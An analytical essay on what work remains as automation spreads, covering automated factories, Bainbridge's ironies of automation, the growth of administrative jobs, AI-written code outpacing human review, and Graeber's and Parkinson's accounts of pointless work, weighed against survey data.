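Markoff (2012), in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, describes a Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms assemble electric shavers in three shifts a day, all year round. One arm puts three bends in a pair of connector wires and slips them into holes almost too small to see. Markoff reports several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at the company's plant in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled shavers by hand. If several dozen means 40, there is one worker for about every three arms. The tenfold difference is only a rough guide to the labour saved, since the two plants may not have made the same number of shavers.

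Keeping 40 posts filled around the clock would take about 170 people. The whole Drachten site employed 1,700 people in 2024, according to Dutch News' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024). The site also makes other products and Philips develops new ones there, so the rest were not all administrators. Still, counting only the people who work beside the robots greatly understates how many it takes to run such a business.

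The timetable below is an invented day at a factory of this kind.

| Time | What people do | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | Exceptions: free a bent wire that has stopped an arm | Physical |
| 06:00 | Planning: choose which models to make first, given the orders and the parts in stock | Desk |
| 07:00 | Setting up: fit new grippers for the next model and run test pieces | Physical |
| 09:00 | Maintenance: replace a worn bearing before it fails | Physical |
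| 11:00 | Purchasing: find another supplier when a delivery of wire is late | Desk |
| 13:00 | Inspection: take finished shavers apart to look for faults the cameras can't see | Physical |
| 14:00 | Sales: agree a price and delivery date with a retailer | Desk |
| 15:00 | Compliance: update the safety records after a change of battery | Desk |
| 16:00 | Answering for faults: decide whether to recall a batch that overheats | Desk |

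Most of the remaining work can wait for the day shift, so a factory can be nearly empty at night and still need a substantial day staff. Workshops that run machine tools overnight commonly keep one person nearby in case something jams.

China's "dark factories" divide the work in a similar way. At a machine-tool maker in Shenyang, driverless carts bring parts to the machines and robot arms load them. A manager told Xinhua that one worker used to look after two machines at most. The factory's software monitors for smoking, which suggests people still go in. At a mine's processing plant, robots inspect and clean the building while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away.

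SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports the company's own figure of 81 percent automation for its Changping phone factory, which is often called fully automated. People there do supervision and maintenance. The vice-chairman of a Foxconn subsidiary said its lights-off plants also still need people to make decisions, according to KrASIA's *With its lights-off factory, iPhone manufacturer Foxconn leads in Industry 4.0*.

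Car assembly is further from running without workers. Hansen (2026) reports in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* that Hyundai uses over 300 robots in general assembly, where most plants might have 30, and that 500 people work among them. Some supervise the robots from tablets. Others still position seat belts by hand and make sure buttons snap into place.

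### Bainbridge's ironies

Some of these tasks stay with people because, as in other work, they vary too much or come up too rarely to automate. A wire bends differently each time, and a plant may change its grippers too seldom to justify a machine for the job. The remaining tasks can also be harder than the automated ones.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge writes about people who run industrial processes from control rooms. She points out that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer can't think how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary set of tasks and little support for doing them.

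The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. When almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down figures without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct.

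Taking over from the automation is harder still. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Operators who only watch lose this skill, and they need it most when something has already gone wrong. They also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. People who ran processes by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators don't have time for that in an emergency. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the plant to manual.

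As machines become more reliable, operators get less practice at handling faults. If a fault happens once a month and about four people share a round-the-clock post, each of them deals with it about three times a year. If engineers reduce it to once every two years, each person deals with it about once in eight years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

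Bainbridge's argument is strongest for processes that can't stop, such as flying an aircraft. A jammed shaver line can switch itself off until a technician arrives. Bainbridge also explains why the remaining work is difficult, but that doesn't determine how many people it takes, since an essential operator can be the only person in the building.

### Responsibility and coordination

Another of Bainbridge's reasons for keeping people is that the public won't accept high-risk systems without them. The law has a similar effect in less dangerous industries. A company that sells electric shavers in the European Union, for example, has to declare that they meet the safety rules, and a named person signs the declaration on its behalf. If the shavers overheat, customers and regulators hold the company responsible, whether people or robots assembled them.

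A legal requirement can therefore keep a person in a process even after software can do the task. It may need little of that person's time, since one signature can cover a product model that sells a million units. The effect is larger where the law reserves the whole task for a licensed professional. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga allowed for this kind of barrier in their estimates.

Coordination takes more labour, but supervising a larger workforce is only a small part of it. If every ten people need one supervisor, 100 workers need ten foremen and one manager, or 11 supervisors in all. A thousand workers need 111, so the ratio of supervisors to workers stays at about 11 percent.

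Specialisation also adds administrative work, meaning work that coordinates, records, authorises or checks production without making or delivering the product. Wallis and North (1986) argue in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* that people who trade repeatedly and know each other need few formalities, while strangers need detailed contracts and ways to enforce them. As transport became cheaper in the nineteenth century, companies bought from and sold to more strangers. Expensive machinery also paid off only at high output, so factories needed a steady supply of materials and a dependable way to sell what they made. Companies therefore built large purchasing and sales departments. In this account, automating production is one cause of administrative work.

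### Measuring the growth of administration

Wallis and North divided occupations into those that mainly handle transactions and those that mainly make or move things, and used the division to measure how American employment and spending had shifted. More recently, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much employers pay employees to follow government rules, using records of who works at each site and what their occupations involve.

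| Measure | Result | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction occupations in manufacturing | 12.5% of workers in 1910, 30.2% in 1970 | Managers, clerks, sales staff, foremen, inspectors, accountants, lawyers, guards | Engineers, repairers, work bought from other firms |
| Transaction sector, compared with national output | 24–26% in 1870, 47–55% in 1970 | All the costs of trade, finance, insurance and property firms; pay for transaction occupations elsewhere; part of government | Time that buyers and sellers spend without pay; office buildings and equipment in other industries |
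| Compliance labour | 1.3–3.3% of a firm's wage bill, 2002–2014 | Employees' time spent on regulatory tasks | Outside lawyers and accountants |

In 1910, American manufacturers employed one transaction worker for every seven other workers. By 1970, they employed one for every 2.3. Administration grew over this period. Without that growth, two thirds of the other workers would have had to lose their jobs to produce the same change. In the whole economy, the number of clerks rose sixteenfold, from 0.9 million in 1900 to 14.2 million in 1970, while the number of foremen rose tenfold. The increase in clerks made up just over half of the increase in all transaction occupations.

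The transaction sector is a much broader category than administration. The 55 percent includes military, foreign-affairs and veterans' spending equal to 9 percent of national output, because Wallis and North treat national defence as protecting property. It also includes bank cleaners' wages. For government, the lower figure of 47 percent counts only the pay of transaction workers and the armed forces. Trade grew only from 16 to 18 percent of output, while finance, insurance and property grew from 4 to 12 percent.

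The pay of transaction workers in industries that mainly make or do something else is the part closest to the work left over in an automated factory. It rose from about 2 to 10 percent of national output. Some of the increase may not be real, because early censuses seem to have missed many clerks. A small-workshop owner who spent half the day on paperwork could bias the early figures in either direction, depending on which occupation the census recorded. Wallis and North think the upward trend is too strong to be explained by such errors, which seems right for a fivefold rise. But cities, railways and government also grew over the same century, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from automation. They also end in 1970, before computers reached most offices.

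Regulation accounts for only a small part of administrative work. Even the broader estimate by Trebbi and colleagues, which includes corporate tax compliance, was $239 billion in 2014, or a thirtieth of the wage bill. Regulation's share of the wage bill rose between 2002 and 2014 by about 7 percent on the narrow definition and 8 percent on the broad one, according to indices in NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*. Including the work that firms send to outside advisers wouldn't change the estimate much. Industry surveys cited in Trebbi and colleagues' research brief on the study put that work at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

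In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang find that firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of their payroll on compliance. Their share is 47 percent greater than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than that of the largest. Big companies can evidently spread some of the work over more output, as they can with the fixed cost of a machine.

### Whether administration is what remains last

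Language models weaken the expectation that a fully mechanised economy would consist largely of administrators. That expectation was reasonable because, for most of the twentieth century, machines reduced the labour needed to make things while the number of clerks grew. But clerical work, the part of administration that grew most, consists almost entirely of handling information. In the shaver factory's timetable of nine tasks, software can already help with all five that are done at a desk, while freeing the wire and changing the bearing still have to be done by hand.

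Drafting documents for regulators is an example of the change. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company has to submit a long application. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), an AI system reduced the time needed for a first draft by about 97 percent, and experts then corrected and completed the text. If drafting used to take 100 hours and checking takes 50 either way, the total falls from 150 hours to 53, and checking rises from a third of the work to 94 percent. Even instant drafting would then save only three more hours.

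#### Code that nobody has time to read

Software companies have reached this point on a large scale. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. In records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, the average active developer went from proposing 21 changes a month to 44. By the end of that period, about 90 percent of changes were labeled as written by AI.

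The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Applied to every 100 changes submitted before the target, these percentages give roughly the following:

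| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before. But the number of changes they commented on in writing grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the number that no person had looked at increased ninefold. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, or may have paid as little attention as Bainbridge's operator copying figures into a log.

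The share of changes that the company later had to reverse didn't rise, which is decent evidence that quality didn't fall suddenly. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses slower problems, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain. Output per developer doubled, but they can't say exactly how much of the increase came from AI. They estimate that AI raised output to between about 1.5 times and twice its old level. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it.

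#### AI as the checker

If people can't keep up, AI can do more of the checking. In an early test in academic publishing, the AI conference AAAI gave authors and reviewers AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49 percent agreed that the reviews had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

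*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had, it was correct 82 percent of the time. However, AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21 percent of comparisons, against 3 percent for human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human reviewer, because two AI reviewers are more likely to notice, and presumably to miss, the same things. The study recommends adding AI to a human panel instead of replacing it.

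That may not hold if the volume keeps growing. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and predicts that AI will eventually both write and review the papers. The software company had already moved some way in that direction within a year.

#### What is left for people in the office

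The older order has thus partly reversed, and the remaining desk work is mainly deciding, approving and taking responsibility. These cases come from software, science and drug applications, though, and don't show how many people a payroll or purchasing department will need. Invoices and orders in those departments are also easier to check than a scientific paper, because a program can compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note.

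When checking does need a person, that person has to know the subject. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review of research for which a language model chose the papers and wrote the text. The review seemed competent at first, but only someone who knew the field could spot its faults, and correcting them meant reading the papers.

Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. *AI and the ironies of automation*, by the software blogger ufried, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who supervise AI agents. Most people who now check AI's code and documents learned by writing their own. The ADP payroll records show employers hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, so fewer beginners are getting that practice. Unless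 AI becomes good enough to check its own work, companies could run short of competent reviewers even as they need fewer people to write code and documents.

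## Whether the work that remains is busywork

The growth of clerical work would have surprised anyone who expected machines to give people more free time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought people would still need some work to be contented, and suggested sharing what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

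The income forecast was fairly good. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, which multiplies it about sevenfold in a century. People took most of that gain as income rather than as shorter hours. If they had cut a 45-hour week to 15 hours and given up two thirds of their income, they would still have been more than twice as rich as in 1930.

Working hours did fall, though. Wikiwand's *Bullshit Jobs* cites a reviewer's figures for the average British worker of 56 hours a week in 1900 and 31 in 2018, about three fifths of the way from 56 hours to 15. Some of that fall came before 1930, and the 2018 average probably includes many part-time workers.

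Keynes's essay contains one possible reason why hours didn't fall further. People can satisfy their need for food and shelter, but some also want to be better off than others, and that desire may have no limit because everyone else is getting richer too. The anthropologist David Graeber proposed a different reason, that much of the work people now do is pointless.

### Useless to whom

Work can seem useless to the person doing it, to the employer, or to society as a whole, and these judgements often disagree.

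| Who gains nothing | Example | Why somebody pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker sees no point in it | A cleaner whose managers treat the work as worthless | The building needs cleaning |
| The employer gets nothing from it | An assistant whose only function is to make a manager look important | The manager does the hiring and the company pays |
| Society gets nothing from it, though the employer profits | A lobbyist whose only function is to cancel out a rival's lobbyist | The employer would lose if only the rival had one |

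Busywork, strictly defined, is work that could stop with no loss to anyone but the person paid to do it. By that definition, the assistant's job is busywork, the cleaner's is not, and the lobbyist's is busywork only if both companies dismiss their lobbyists at the same time. The work Restrepo calls supplementary, such as hospitality, is not busywork, because customers value it even if the economy could grow without more of it.

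### Parkinson's officials

In *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay for The Economist, C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) describes how an office can grow without having more to do. An official who feels overworked could share the job with a colleague, but the colleague would become a rival for promotion. Hiring two subordinates is safer and adds to the official's importance. A single subordinate would become the obvious successor.

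When each subordinate also gets two assistants, seven people do what one did before. They are all busy because they make work for each other. A letter goes through several drafts, and then the senior official stays late to restore the version that one person would have written alone.

Parkinson supports the joke with figures. Between 1914 and 1928, the British navy went from 62 capital ships in commission to 20 and lost about a third of its sailors, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, though Britain had fewer colonies to run by then.

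The figures are better evidence that staff can grow while an organisation shrinks than that the extra staff were useless. Parkinson acknowledges that aircraft and submarines made the navy more complicated, and preparing a colony for independence also takes work. His claim that staff always grow by between 5 and 7 percent a year is part of the joke. Colonial Office staff grew by an average of about 8 percent a year over the whole period, and the growth fits his range only because he leaves out the war years.

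This account requires only that managers gain from having more staff and that their superiors can't easily tell whether the staff are necessary, so it doesn't depend on automation. Competition should limit unnecessary hiring in private companies, but a large, profitable company can probably afford a lot of it.

### Graeber's argument

*On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (Graeber, 2013) argues that automation removed most productive jobs, as Keynes expected, but that pointless jobs replaced them. Professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers grew from a quarter to three quarters of American employment between 1910 and 2000. In Graeber's view, a desire for more goods can't explain this growth, since few of the new jobs involve making or delivering goods. The pursuit of profit can't explain the pointless jobs either, since it gives companies a reason not to pay people they don't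 need. Graeber's explanation is therefore political and moral: people in power find a population with free time threatening, and many people believe that anyone who doesn't work hard deserves nothing.

Graeber (2018), in *Bullshit Jobs*, develops this into a theory. Finance makes its money largely by taking a share of existing wealth, so its managers can spend the proceeds on followers, as feudal lords did. Graeber describes five types of pointless job:

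- Flunkies make a superior look important.
- Goons are there because competitors have them too.
- Duct tapers deal with the effects of a problem that the organisation hasn't fixed.
- Box tickers produce documents showing that something was done.
- Taskmasters supervise people who don't need it, or invent work for them.

Duct tapers aren't doing busywork in the strict sense, because the organisation would suffer if they stopped before somebody fixed the problem. Goons are in the same position as lobbyists. The list therefore combines work that nobody needs with work that a better-run company or a less competitive industry wouldn't need.

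The shift in employment is also weak evidence that the remaining work is busywork, because the growing categories include nurses and teachers. Graeber's stronger evidence is an older analysis in which waiters, barbers, sales clerks and similar workers stayed at about a fifth of the workforce for over a century while jobs handling information grew. But the information jobs include scientists and librarians, and growth in those jobs doesn't show that the work was pointless.

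American universities are Graeber's main example. Between 1985 and 2005, student numbers rose by 56 percent and teaching staff by 50 percent, while administrators increased by 85 percent and their staff by 240 percent. Administrative staff per student more than doubled. Graeber says teaching hadn't become much more complicated. He also says government rules can't be the main cause, because administrators and managers increased by 135 percent at private colleges between 1975 and 2005 but only 66 percent at public ones.

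These figures make it hard to blame rules alone, although they don't adjust for how fast each group of colleges grew. They also count against Graeber's larger claim that pointless jobs replace the jobs that machines take over. If teachers were still lecturing and marking much as before, administration grew even though teaching hadn't been automated, which fits Parkinson's account better.

Graeber also quotes Barack Obama asking what would happen to one to three million people in health insurance if a single public insurer made their work unnecessary. Graeber calls this a possible "smoking gun", in which a president explains why his own health law kept useless jobs. But according to the book's endnote, the interview took place in June 2006, when Obama was a senator and the law was almost four years away. The quotation shows that Obama worried about those jobs, but it doesn't show that his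 worry shaped the law.

### What workers say about their own jobs

Graeber accepts that nobody can measure social value objectively and relies on workers to judge their own jobs. The main evidence is a YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, and a Dutch poll in which 40 percent did. Graeber also assumes that 37 percent of the remaining jobs support the pointless ones, such as cleaning offices where people do pointless work. This would make about 60 percent of all work pointless, but no survey supports the second 37 percent.

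Larger surveys give much lower figures. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used an international survey that asked people whether they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". Of more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries in 2015, 8 percent disagreed, 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and about three quarters agreed. The share who disagreed was 11 percent in private business and 3 percent in the public sector.

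Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, used interviews with 29,784 employees in the 28 countries then in the European Union. The interviewers asked how often people had "the feeling of doing useful work", and 4.8 percent answered rarely or never.

The sociologist Simon Walo analysed a 2015 survey of 1,811 Americans about how often they felt that their work was useful and did some good for society. *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* (University of Zurich, 2023) reports that 19 percent answered "never" or "rarely".

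The wording can change the answer a great deal within a single country, as four results for Britain from 2015 show.

| What the survey asked about | Share giving the negative answer |
|---|---|
| Making a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Being useful to society | 10% |
| Doubting the importance of one's work | 9% |
| The feeling of doing useful work (UK and Ireland together) | 5.6% |

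The YouGov question probably exaggerates the problem, because a person who runs a good corner shop may be useful to the neighbourhood without claiming to contribute to the world. The lowest figure may understate it, because Soffia and colleagues count people who only sometimes feel useful as having useful jobs. If Dur and van Lent's undecided workers were counted with those who disagreed, their figure would rise from 8 to 25 percent. People may also be less willing to call their job useless to an interviewer in their home than on a website.

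Whichever survey question is used, repeating it over time shows no rapid increase in pointless jobs, contrary to what Graeber expected. In the European survey, the share who rarely or never felt useful fell from 7.2 percent in 2005 to 4.8 percent in 2015. Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Corrigendum*, fixed a coding error in their earlier years, and the corrected shares are 12 percent in 1989, 10 percent in 1997 and 2005, and 8 percent in 2015. They see no clear trend.

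#### Which jobs feel useless

In the European data, 15.2 percent of labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport rarely or never felt useful, as did 9.7 percent of a group that includes refuse workers and 8.1 percent of cleaners. Only 1.9 percent of business and administration professionals and 1.3 percent of legal, social and cultural professionals felt the same. Graeber had expected the opposite pattern, with corporate lawyers and administrators finding their work pointless and cleaners and refuse collectors knowing that theirs mattered. Among British workers under 30, 7.2 percent of graduates felt useless at work, compared with 14.6 percent of non-graduates, although Graeber thought student debt pushed graduates into pointless jobs.

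Walo's results give the theory more support. After adjusting for how routine the work was, how much freedom people had and how good their managers were, Walo found that workers in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. Managers and office assistants were also more likely to say this, but lawyers were not.

The two studies can both be right. Manual workers often have little freedom and poor managers, and adjusting for those conditions can make office jobs look worse by comparison. Dur and van Lent's raw figures show high shares in both groups, among finance managers and marketing professionals as well as assemblers and labourers. Walo's sample averages only 86 people per type of job, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even at twice the American average of 19 percent, most people in finance and sales would believe that their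 work has some use.

#### What self-reports can show

These surveys are good evidence that feeling useless is bad for people. Dur and van Lent found that, among workers who care about being useful, those who considered their jobs useless were almost half a standard deviation less satisfied. The difference was about as large as the one associated with job security.

Workers' own reports of whether their jobs are useful are weak evidence of waste. Graeber judges a job both by what would happen if it vanished and by whether the worker finds it useful, and these two tests can disagree. He says the results would be catastrophic if refuse collectors vanished, yet almost one in ten workers in their occupational group rarely or never feels useful. Self-reports can also miss busywork. Parkinson's seven officials were conscientious and overworked, and might all have told a survey that they were useful.

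### Other explanations

**Contests.** Suppose two companies share a $100 million market equally, and each can spend $10 million on persuading the other's customers. If only one does so, it takes 70 percent of the market and keeps $60 million after paying for the campaign, while its rival gets $30 million. If both do, they still share the market equally and keep $40 million each. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend, and $20 million of work changes neither company's share. Adair Turner argues in Project Syndicate's *The Zero-Sum Economy* that more and more economic activity only redistributes income in this way. The theory explains why profitable companies would pay for such work, which Graeber finds mysterious. Its scope is harder to estimate, since most advertising also informs somebody and most lawsuits settle a real dispute.

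**Managers and contractors.** People who control a budget can gain from spending it badly. Graeber quotes a man who worked at an accountancy firm, processing compensation claims for a bank's customers. The firm was paid by the case, and he says it deliberately trained staff wrongly so they would have to redo the work. This is one person's account, but the incentive he describes exists wherever a client can't check how much work a job needs.

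Graeber agrees that government regulation creates box-ticking jobs, but denies that it is the main cause. Estimates of what American firms spend on compliance work are low, which supports his view. Some of that work, such as a battery maker's safety testing, also protects people.

Soffia and colleagues think that poor treatment by managers makes useful work feel useless. In their data, feeling useful was most closely related to having a respectful boss and being able to apply one's own ideas. Dur and van Lent found no such link when they compared the average quality of management in 14 countries' manufacturing industries, but national averages can hide large differences within each country. The data on individuals are better evidence, although unhappiness may lead a worker to rate both the boss and the job poorly.

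Some work may look pointless because the worker can't see its value. The Economist argued in a 2013 reply to Graeber's essay that modern production is so complex that companies divide office work into small, dull pieces, much as factories divided manual work. Each piece can look pointless to the person doing it. Standby work looks pointless because an operator in an automated plant may do nothing useful for months and then prevent an explosion. Unseen value isn't a complete explanation, as the universities show, but it could apply to many jobs in purchasing, logistics and safety.

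The best way to choose between these explanations would be to remove some jobs and see what got worse. Employers seldom publish the results of such tests, but American railways spent decades arguing over one job they wanted to remove.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to tend the fire and maintain boiler pressure. A diesel has no fire, but in 1937 American railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesel locomotives. As diesels replaced steam over the next two decades, the agreement preserved tens of thousands of jobs whose original task had disappeared.

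The railways called this featherbedding, meaning paid work that nobody needs. The union replied that the fireman kept a lookout on the other side of the cab, checked the engines and could help if the engineer fell ill. In 1962 a presidential commission recommended phasing firemen out of freight trains and rail yards. The two sides still couldn't agree, and in August 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by ordering arbitration. That November the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Long-serving firemen could generally stay until they retired or moved to another job.

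The firemen's work was close to busywork in the strict sense, but the arbitrators kept about a tenth of the jobs, and firemen learned to drive trains by riding with engineers. A 1972 settlement preserved the post mainly to train new engineers, so part of its value had been in preparing people for a different job.

The firemen's jobs also lasted because workers had enough bargaining power to keep them, an explanation that doesn't depend on Graeber's theory. Everyone involved knew that the agreement preserved those jobs. Most office workers have no such agreement, so their employers can remove a job as soon as they notice it is unnecessary.

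### Whether AI removes paperwork or multiplies it

Language models make documents much faster to write, which can reduce paperwork or increase it. Suppose a report takes an hour to write and its readers spend 20 minutes on it in total, and AI cuts the writing time to six minutes.

| Minutes of work | Before AI | With AI, same number of reports | With AI, three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60 | 6 | 18 |
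| Reading | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 26 | 78 |

If the number of reports triples, almost all the saving disappears, and the work moves from writers to readers. Something similar happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of code changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers. The extra changes gave reviewers more to check, though they weren't necessarily busywork.

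Poor AI output makes more work for the people who receive it. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty percent said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with on average. These figures are self-reported, and recipients can't always tell whether AI wrote something. The survey also didn't subtract the time that good AI output saves, so it doesn't show that AI makes offices less productive overall.

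Whether the remaining work is busywork depends largely on whether anyone has to read the documents it produces. A program can write a monthly report that nobody opens, and nothing is lost when a box ticker no longer spends hours on it. A contract or safety assessment still needs a competent reader, and in a contest each side can use AI to produce more material that the other has to answer. If companies let AI do the reading as well, Parkinson's drafts could circulate between programs with almost no human labour. People would then be involved only where somebody has to take responsibility for the result.

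AI does less to remove jobs that exist for status, because a program doesn't give a manager the importance that a large staff does. Graeber's theory also implies that employers will create new pointless jobs as software takes over useful ones. So far, American payroll records suggest otherwise for young people. Employers have been hiring fewer of them into the office jobs most exposed to AI, whereas the theory predicts that employers would create other work to keep them occupied.
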